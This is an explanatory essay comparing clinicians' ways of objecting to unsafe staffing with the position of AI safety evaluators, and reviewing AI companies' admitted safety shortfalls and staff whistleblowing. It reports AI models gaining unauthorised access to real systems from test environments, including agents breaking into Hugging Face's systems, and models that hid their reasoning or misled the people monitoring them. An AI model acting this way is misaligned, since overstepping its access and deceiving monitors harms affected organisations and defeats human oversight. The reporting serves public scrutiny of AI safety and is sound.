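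Some Texas nurses apparently don't know how to object to an unsafe assignment. Kincheloe writes in *Invoking Safe Harbor* that nurses who feel their assignment is unsafe regularly contact the Texas Nurses Association's hotline to ask what to do. *Vital Signs*, in the same nursing magazine, advises employers to remove punitive language and stigma from peer review. The stigma is understandable because Texas also uses peer review to decide whether to report a nurse to the board for her mistakes, so a nurse who hears the term may think of accusation before protection.

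Virginia's pharmacists were more forthcoming in public than one might expect from a low number of forms on file. The emergency rule drew nearly 200 comments, according to WHRO (2023). "We are not practicing pharmacy in the public's best interest," one person wrote. People who are content rarely comment on regulations, so these comments are weak evidence about the average pharmacy, but they show that some staff were willing to describe serious problems once someone outside the company asked. The board received no comments on the permanent version. Conditions may have improved by then, or people may have seen no point in repeating themselves.

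There is even less evidence that the forms change staffing. An official economic analysis in the Virginia Register of Regulations reports that the pharmacy board believes understaffed pharmacies may need to hire people, but that was a prediction made before the permanent rule took effect. The Canton store had to change because investigators came and the board had power over its licence. Without such power behind them, forms can pile up unanswered, as staffing warnings did at Stafford Hospital before the Mid Staffordshire scandal.

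### The duty to speak up and the Bawa-Garba case

British doctors have to raise staffing problems even if their hospital has no form for it. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses them, requires a doctor to act if inadequate premises, equipment or other resources put patients at risk. She should fix the problem if she can. Otherwise she must raise it with her employer, and she should record what she did. Nurses have a similar duty under their regulator's code. A doctor who keeps quiet about a dangerous rota may therefore be failing in her professional duty.

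After the case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, many doctors doubted that speaking up would help them. In February 2011, she was a trainee paediatrician at Leicester Royal Infirmary and had recently returned from maternity leave. She was covering for an absent colleague when Jack Adcock, aged six, arrived seriously ill. The consultant was away teaching for much of the day, and a computer failure delayed test results. She did not recognise how ill Jack was, and he died of sepsis that evening.

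A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and the judge gave her a suspended prison sentence. In 2017, a medical tribunal took the hospital's failings into account and suspended her from practice for a year. The GMC thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off the medical register in January 2018, on the basis that the tribunal had not respected the jury's verdict. In August, the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. It held that the tribunal could consider the hospital's failings when deciding her sanction, even though the jury had found her personally guilty. She was later allowed to return to work under conditions.

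The hospital's failings helped to save her career but did not prevent her conviction, and it took seven years and two appeals in the tribunal case alone to establish how much they counted. The outcomes differed because the jury had to decide whether her treatment of one child was so bad that it was criminal, while the tribunal had to decide what to do about a doctor with an otherwise good record who had made those mistakes in a badly run department.

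A written objection that morning would have proved that she had asked for help. It might also have brought another doctor to the unit, which would have been far more useful. But the prosecution was about clinical decisions during the day, and a note about staffing would not have explained those away. Texas tells nurses that safe harbor does not affect criminal liability. A record helps much more against an accusation that someone said nothing than against an accusation that she did the work badly.

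The case also made doctors afraid of writing things down. Trainees keep notes reflecting on their mistakes, and many believed that the prosecution had used hers against her. Her medical defence organisation said the notes had not been part of the evidence before the jury, but the fear persisted. The government asked Norman Williams, a surgeon, to review how the law on gross negligence manslaughter applied in healthcare. His 2018 report recommended that the GMC lose its right to appeal against tribunal decisions and its power to demand such notes from doctors, though a criminal court could still obtain them.

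A staffing objection is less risky for its author than a written reflection on her own errors, because it describes conditions the employer controls and is written before anyone is hurt. It can still harm her if it is vague, or if she says safe work is impossible and then continues as though nothing were wrong. An AI evaluator should therefore say which tests she can complete properly and which she can't, as the Gießen guidance advises for unfinished tasks.

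### What AI staff do not have

The largest difference between clinicians and AI evaluators is that clinicians need a licence. A Texas nurse can lose hers by accepting an unsafe assignment, so she has a strong personal reason to object and her employer has a reason to take the objection seriously. An AI evaluator has no licence to lose, which spares her some of the fear that followed the Bawa-Garba case. But if she refuses to sign, the company can give the work to someone more willing to sign, who needs no particular qualification.

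Health workers also have regulators who can check staffing in person. A pharmacy inspector can visit a store, ask for the staffing forms and compare them with the queue at the counter. By contrast, SB 53 does not require an AI company to retain staffing requests or explain why it refused them.

The English reforms and the American objection forms depend on unions. The BMA could enter a formal dispute on behalf of thousands of doctors and secure fines against employers. AI safety staff rarely bargain collectively, and a team of two evaluators has little leverage. But their skills are scarce, and a company that struggles to recruit them may listen to a group letter, particularly if the signatories could easily find work at a competitor.

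The harm from understaffing is easier to see in a hospital than in AI evaluation. A nurse can name the eight patients in her care, and many hospitals have some idea of how many patients one nurse can safely look after. The evaluator is worried about strangers whom a hacker might attack months after the launch, or not at all. She also has no accepted standard for how many person-days a test of computer intrusion needs, so a manager can always suggest that 18 are enough. A written requirement of 30, agreed before anyone set the launch date, would serve the same purpose as a nurse-to-patient ratio.

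Evaluators have an advantage over health workers because a model's release can usually be delayed. Most of these schemes let a nurse object but still expect her to work, because patients would get even less care if she left an understaffed ward. A company that adopted a staffing form for evaluators could hold the launch until someone had answered the form, much as the NRC holds a disputed document.

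## Shortfalls that AI companies have admitted

Outsiders cannot inspect an AI company's staffing forms the way an inspector can inspect a pharmacy's, so they mostly have to rely on what the companies publish about themselves. Most of the evidence is about Anthropic because it has published far more about its own failures than its competitors have. This does not mean that it fails more often.

### Anthropic's first review

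In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four departures from it.

| Requirement | What happened | Anthropic's explanation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluations every three months | The latest set finished three days late | The teams used the time to improve the tests | The interval became six months |
| Certain placeholder tests of autonomy | The teams used other tests without amending the policy | The new tests were better and the rule was ambiguous | New wording removed the ambiguity |
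| Enough effort to bring out a model's full abilities | Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step | The risk of a large underestimate was low | Staff began to track such gaps |
| A safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale before a danger threshold | The tests in one subject area were not designed to establish it | No technique could predict that far with confidence | A more general requirement replaced the margin |

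The missing techniques matter more than the late evaluations. A model that testers have not pushed hard can look safer than it is, whereas three extra days of testing probably improved the results. Anthropic, assessing its own work, judged that all four departures posed minimal risk.

Three of the four departures led Anthropic to change the wording of the policy, and only the missing techniques led it to change what staff did. Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also advertised a new post, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the many teams. Anthropic did not blame any of the departures on a lack of staff or a competitor.

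### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic made a much more serious admission in the risk report it published on 14 August 2026. The company uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. But the classifiers did not run until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges.

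A software setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no one who might have noticed the problem saw the unfiltered conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic now thinks that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. The policy in force at the time allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users if Anthropic controlled their access and monitored them. The contractor platforms hardly met that condition, because the vetting was poor and there were no logs.

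To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the conversations from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, although staff would not have seen a dangerous conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

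When Anthropic published its previous risk report in February 2026, the filters were still off and it had not considered the contractor platforms. It has since raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. A form like the NRC's or the Texas nurses' could not have revealed this shortfall, because somebody has to know that something is wrong before filling one out.

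The Next Web describes a second failure on the same platforms. Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

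Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave another of its models access to internal documents and asked it to look for omissions in the draft. The model's criticisms were that one section was too reassuring, that the company had relied on a faulty mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, and that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but published the report without addressing the first two in more detail, which it said would have been worth doing with more time.

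The commentator thezvi had doubted that these reports would be useful, but he changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He found Anthropic's report moderately encouraging, assuming the company was not leaving out the worst.

Outside reviewers can test the conclusions a company draws from its evidence, even if they can't find every omission. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, even after it had shown METR unpublished material. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the section in response, and recommends reading its review of the original text because the review preserves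 a record of what Anthropic first submitted.

### Accidents in test environments

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from test environments run by other organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the changes that followed. The company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices. It also extended its monitoring of AI agents inside the company and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

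Asking the partners for a commitment in August suggests that some of them had not made one before. If so, the partners had no common written rule about isolating the tests, so nobody broke one. A company that counts only breaches of its policy would miss this kind of failure.

OpenAI had similar trouble that summer, and The Next Web reports that the company disclosed two more models escaping their tests. OpenAI responded to inadequate safeguards by pausing its largest planned training run, accepting a delay and some commercial cost instead of only promising to do better.

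### How Anthropic grades its own roadmap

Anthropic's roadmap goals have target dates, and the company keeps the old wording after it completes or drops a goal. *Previous goals* (2026) therefore lets readers compare what Anthropic planned with what it later said it had done.

Companies did meet some of their goals. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could get around its own biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the outside participants in its reward programme could. It finished almost three months early, with an automated system that matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons.

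Anthropic promised to "thoroughly red-team" (try hard to disprove) its arguments that its models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as intended. The goal was due on 1 October 2026. On 19 October, the company wrote that it had done this work less extensively than it had intended, but gave no reason. It marked the goal as retired, though "partly missed" would have been more informative.

Anthropic marked a security project as completed even though its staff had done "other work" instead of focusing on the physical security controls in the project description. This is easier to defend because the September deadline applied only to an inventory of needed components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, and Anthropic did produce the inventory. But readers have to compare the goal with the update to find out what "completed" covers.

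Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, so the next one is due by about mid-February 2027 and should explain what happened to the alignment work.

### Missed dates and allegations at other companies

Outsiders can sometimes spot a shortfall without an admission if the company has promised something specific by a specific date. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said that it would release a revised version within three months, but did not do so until August. Similarly, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and did not publish its model card, the document that describes a model's testing, until weeks later. Google said, perhaps sincerely, that the first release was experimental, but people outside the company were already using the model.

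An allegation needs more care than an admission, because the company may dispute what its rule required. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

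OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a highly capable model could also work autonomously for long periods, and it did not believe this one could. The two sides therefore disagreed about the meaning of the text as well as the model's abilities. The allegation does not establish that OpenAI missed a commitment, but it shows why an ambiguous safety rule is a problem for a company that can be fined for breaking it.

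Meta's record is harder to assess. Until the noncompliance procedure it described to the Future of Life Institute is working, Meta will have trouble counting its departures from its safety commitments, let alone publishing them.

### What version 3.0 changed

A company that cannot meet a rule can also change it. Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since amended four times. The original 2023 policy set out a simple response to missing safeguards.

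| | 2023 (version 1.0) | 2025 (version 2.2) | July 2026 (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a model needs safeguards that are not ready | Pause scaling or delay release | Promptly reduce the risk to an acceptable level until they are ready | Explain in a risk report whether the benefits justify the risk; promise a delay only in certain competitive situations |
| If a rival's models are dangerous | This does not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous | Anthropic might lower its own requirements, after acknowledging the risk publicly | Anthropic may weigh its own contribution against the risk that rivals already create |

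In a footnote to the original policy, Anthropic refused to let other companies' language models justify weaker safeguards, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". Competitors became a consideration in the policy in October 2024, in a different footnote that *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes. In version 3.0, they are part of the main argument, which treats safety as a collective action problem.

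Anthropic also gives practical reasons for changing its policy. It notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first version, but can now browse the web, run code and act by themselves. It found that specifying safeguards for future models in advance was too rigid, and now prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe. This is plausible, since the original policy set a precise sixfold margin that nobody knew how to measure.

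The main objection is that Anthropic now judges its own argument. thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the decision depends heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company accountable, must also approve the report. The trust can also request an outside review of a report, but had not done so by August 2026, according to The Next Web.

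GovAI's preference for honest limits over promises that nobody will follow is a fair reply to thezvi, but it does not remove his objection. Under the original policy, an evaluator who found a required safeguard missing could cite a rule requiring the company to stop. The same finding is now a weakness in an argument, which executives who want to release the model can still judge strong enough. They may well be right, but the evaluator has less leverage.

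### Telling a better rule from an easier one

A company's stated reason for revising a rule rarely shows whether it could have met the old one, so it helps to check whether the company has cited new evidence and whether its models or safeguards would have failed the old rule.

One of Anthropic's smaller changes fares well on the first question. As part of the retired alignment goal, the company checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing. Outsiders cannot see the data, but the company has at least described the result of a check that could have found something the reviews missed.

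In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal one. The same month, it released its first models with the corresponding weapons safeguards. Anthropic argued that dangerous users were more likely to trick a model than to steal it, and that few employees could manage a theft. Those arguments are reasonable, but the company could have made them a year earlier, and it cited no new finding. Given the timing, nobody outside the company can rule out that it would have failed the stricter standard, though the timing does not prove that it would have.

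In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a 2023 commitment to define tests for each new safety level before training models at the level below it. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asks what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic cannot simply change the policy at any time, because the board must approve each change after consulting the trust. This reply answers a charge of carelessness, but it leaves unclear whether Anthropic could have written the tests in time.

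The hardest case concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team to produce them. It now covers only models that could replace the rare experts such a team would otherwise need. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. A model that gives significant help seems very much like one the old threshold would have covered. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger better, and it may be right.

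Anthropic could settle many of these doubts by adding a sentence to its change log that states whether any current model or safeguard would have failed the previous version's requirements. It came close with version 3.0, when it said that it could not promise to follow the stricter recommendations on its own. Readers therefore know that the change was partly about feasibility and can argue about whether it was justified.

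### What companies leave out

Admissions cover only the problems that a company has found, recorded and chosen to publish. The missing filters went unrecorded for eleven months at a company that was looking for such risks. If a team runs only 18 of 30 planned person-days of tests and tells no one, there may be no record of the shortfall, particularly if the results look good.

The number of internal complaints is also missing. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board include reports that the company could not substantiate, but it has not promised to publish a count. If an investigation confirms a report of a material safety risk, the company must tell the board and "may" tell the public. Readers therefore cannot tell whether employees reported the published shortfalls or managers found them some other way.

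A third party now has to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could look for required tests that nobody ran, even if no one had complained. The reviewer will not assess whether the company's decisions were wise.

This evidence is least reliable for comparing companies. The Next Web notes that no rival of Anthropic has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. If readers treat the longest list of admissions as proof of the worst conduct, other companies will have a good reason not to publish their own.

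## AI company staff who raised shortfalls

Employees sometimes describe failures that their companies have not disclosed, usually after resigning. Since 2024, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have complained publicly about too little computing power, rushed tests, weak security and a race to build AI that some of them think no company can pursue safely. For each case, it is useful to know whether anyone recorded the problem in writing inside the company and whether the complaint changed a decision.

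### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. The company promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on this work over four years. The team of about 20 people needed that computing power to run its experiments.

Both of the team's leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, Fortune cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and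 had never given it anything close to 20%.

But OpenAI had not said when in the four years it would deliver the computing power. Spread evenly, it came to 5% of the 2023 total each year. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of it in the last year, a team that had received very little after ten months could not yet prove a shortfall. With a schedule of quarterly amounts, the team could have checked whether OpenAI was behind.

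Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. But the company disbanded the team and spread its work among other groups, so Leike's complaint did not get the researchers their computing power. By late August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Such lists are weaker evidence than they seem because people leave for many reasons, and Schulman said he was not leaving over a lack of support for safety research.

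### A week to test GPT-4o

The case most like the understaffed evaluation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported, again from unnamed sources, that the safety team had come under pressure to finish a new set of tests in about a week to keep OpenAI's launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. It had also promised the White House in 2023 to test new models before releasing them.

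OpenAI answered that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that it had completed them, but that this was not the best way to work and OpenAI was rethinking it.

If that account is right, OpenAI met the requirement, but by straining its staff in a way that no launch form would show. In the worked example, the two evaluators could supply all 30 person-days in nine days if each worked more than 13 hours a day. Their manager could then truthfully write "evaluation complete" without revealing that the team was too small or that tired people had run the last tests. It isn't public whether anyone at OpenAI objected in writing before the launch. The complaints came too late to affect GPT-4o, but they may have changed how the company scheduled later tests.

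### Aschenbrenner's memo

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. By his own account, he showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a serious security incident, he sent an updated version to members of the board, and HR gave him a formal warning for doing so.

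OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about future safety measures. He said he had removed anything sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which was normal practice at the time. He also said OpenAI had told him that the security memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised, including to the board, led to his departure.

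The memo is good evidence that he raised the risk and that his warning reached people with the authority to act. It doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed him. Both sides agree that he sent a document outside the company, but they disagree about how much that mattered. It is also not known whether the board ordered any security improvements in response.

### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. He described the terms to Vox journalist Kelsey Piper.

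Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from them. This complaint produced the clearest change of all the 2024 complaints, probably because Piper had documents to prove the problem and OpenAI could fix it by changing a contract, without delaying a model or taking computing power from another team.

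OpenAI had used the agreements since at least 2019, so for about five years departing employees who had seen a safety commitment go unmet had a strong financial reason not to mention it. The small number of public complaints from those years is therefore weak evidence of how well the company kept its promises.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to tolerate open criticism and stop using agreements that forbid it, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. A month later, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces a rule against agreements that obstruct reports to it. They alleged that OpenAI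 had made staff give up any financial reward for such reports and ask permission before contacting federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the terms forbidding criticism.

OpenAI first published its reporting policy that October. The pressure probably helped, although the company did not adopt everything the signatories wanted. This made later complaints less risky for the people making them, but it did not give any safety team more staff or time.

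### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Two years later, in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about competition, the cause of shortfalls that no manager can remove. "Pacing" means slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, coined the term, according to a letter she later wrote with two colleagues.

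The signatories wrote that industry, government and society might need the option of gaining time to deal with new risks, and pointed to the competitive pressure on any company that acts alone. They included Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Wang counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8–10% of staff at the leading developers, in a post that thezvi quotes. The rest may have disagreed, never seen the letter or preferred not to sign publicly.

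Some of the most powerful people in the industry signed the letter alongside their staff, saying in effect that they could not slow down alone. Wang describes it as a request for the US government to pace AI development. That makes sense if competition is what keeps companies from slowing down, since a government can bind several of them at once. Junior employees also took fairly little risk in signing something that their chief executive or chief scientist had signed.

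The letter had to be vague to get such broad agreement. It doesn't specify an unmet requirement, a responsible person or a deadline for a reply, so readers can't later check whether a particular company responded. Amodei published more detailed proposals in September, and Anthropic delayed the start of a training run in November. It is hard to credit the letter for either, because Amodei, who signed it along with his employees, already held the view it expressed.

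### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from the summer of 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

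He mostly objects to competition among AI companies. He moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, but concluded that this competition makes compromises on safety inevitable, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his interview with the Wall Street Journal. He believes no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks unless governments intervene or the whole industry slows down. Anthropic's channel for reporting noncompliance would have been little use to him, because an investigator would have had no particular rule to check.

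Anthropic did not comment immediately, but some of its senior researchers did. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems behave as intended, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%, but stressed that current models pose relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that worry about such outcomes tends to grow with seniority. Both wrote under their own names while working there, which suggests that Anthropic tolerated blunt public criticism, at least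 from senior staff.

Coxon addressed people outside the company, and politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the posts "highly concerning". On 5 October, Coxon took his warning to a New York City Council hearing. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear and had urged other AI whistleblowers to testify while members considered a package of AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A city council can question company representatives in public, although it cannot slow an international race.

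In the same week as the resignation, OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access. Coxon and the events of the summer, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face, may each have hastened that promise.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. All three had publicly criticised OpenAI or the industry's direction, and Korbak had been especially vocal about whether people could still monitor Astra, the company's new model.

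The dismissed employees say that OpenAI gave them these reasons:

| | Reason given, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was the technical contact for METR's investigation, so talking to it was his job |
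| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked |

Korbak says he was told the reason for his firing only in conversation and received nothing in writing, not even an example of what he had said to METR. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

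On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter that they had sent to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They called their dismissals pretextual in accompanying posts, and denied having told a news site about the difficulties of monitoring Astra. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. They worried that companies would lose one way of monitoring models, which is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, so that colleagues would not have to guess what was allowed.

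OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, described a thorough investigation, and the company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that each of them had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. KJZZ reported that a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations in a memo to staff and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

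Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI could have found real violations by people whose criticism it also disliked, and an employer may dismiss one person for a small breach it would overlook in another. The public evidence doesn't show what happened. OpenAI has not said which documents or messages were involved, and thezvi accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons for that. He reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history, including Aschenbrenner's dismissal. That history is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't establish what the three researchers did two years later.

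Legal caution better explains why OpenAI might withhold details from the public than why it would withhold them from the person it is dismissing. Wang's case should be the easiest to check, because the company presumably has a log of who opened the mailbox and a record of any request to remove her access. Korbak's case depends on what OpenAI had authorised him to tell METR. If those instructions were in writing, an independent lawyer could compare them with his messages.

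The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to narrow METR's access or stop working with it. OpenAI's November agreement with METR continued the relationship, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the dismissals, because a company might dismiss people unfairly and still carry out their recommendations, especially ones it had already promised to follow.

Colleagues who stayed can't be sure of avoiding a breach that nobody has described to them, and this uncertainty may harm them as much as the dismissals did.

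### Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI later in October and explained why in an essay for the Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* that in his three and a half years there, he had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

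Robinson criticised OpenAI's general method of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear, which the company calls iterative deployment. He thinks this amounts to optimism that things can be fixed later, at a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". He wants AI developers to borrow more from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he also wants new scientific methods for making sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

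OpenAI has long argued that real use reveals problems that no laboratory test would find. This argument is good when the damage is small and reversible, but much weaker for the loss of control that worries Robinson. The company responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both that year, but after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. This timing tends to support his complaint that the company reacts to failures.

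Robinson felt that he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If he is right, a crowded launch calendar causes shortfalls and also leaves staff too little time to object to them before work starts on the next release. The essay has not led to any known change at OpenAI, and its argument is so general that its success is hard to measure. A list of the tests the company cut short for each of the 12 launches would have been easier to act on, but Robinson might have needed confidential information to write one.

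### Unnamed staff in November

On 24 November 2026, Axios published the broadest account so far of worries inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful models they had built. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a misleading version of it.

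The staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people who knew the models feared that executives would put profit first.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, citing its delay to a recent training run. Neither spokesperson contradicted the employees' main worry. Anthropic's went further than some of the employees did, by implying that a model can still be dangerous if it isn't released.

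More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but it doesn't show how common the fear is at companies with thousands of employees. The sources include people outside both companies, and Mills does not say how many work at each. Their anonymity is understandable seven weeks after the dismissals at OpenAI, but an executive who reads an anonymous quotation doesn't know which model, test or safeguard the speaker had in mind, and doesn't have to answer in writing.

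Politicians reacted within hours. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Late that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The employees' objections may have contributed to the pause, as may test results, customers or the company's own plans, but no public information shows which of these did.

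### Why settled concerns stay out of sight

When a manager finds two more evaluators by the fourth morning, there is no resignation and no story.

Suppose that employees at one company raise 100 shortfalls in a year. Managers fix 90 of them, and two of the remaining ten reach the newspapers. Readers see two complaints that the company ignored and may conclude that it ignores all of them. At a second company, managers fix only ten out of 100, and the employees behind the other 90 stay quiet because they fear losing their jobs or their shares. Readers see nothing at all and may think better of the second company. (These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.)

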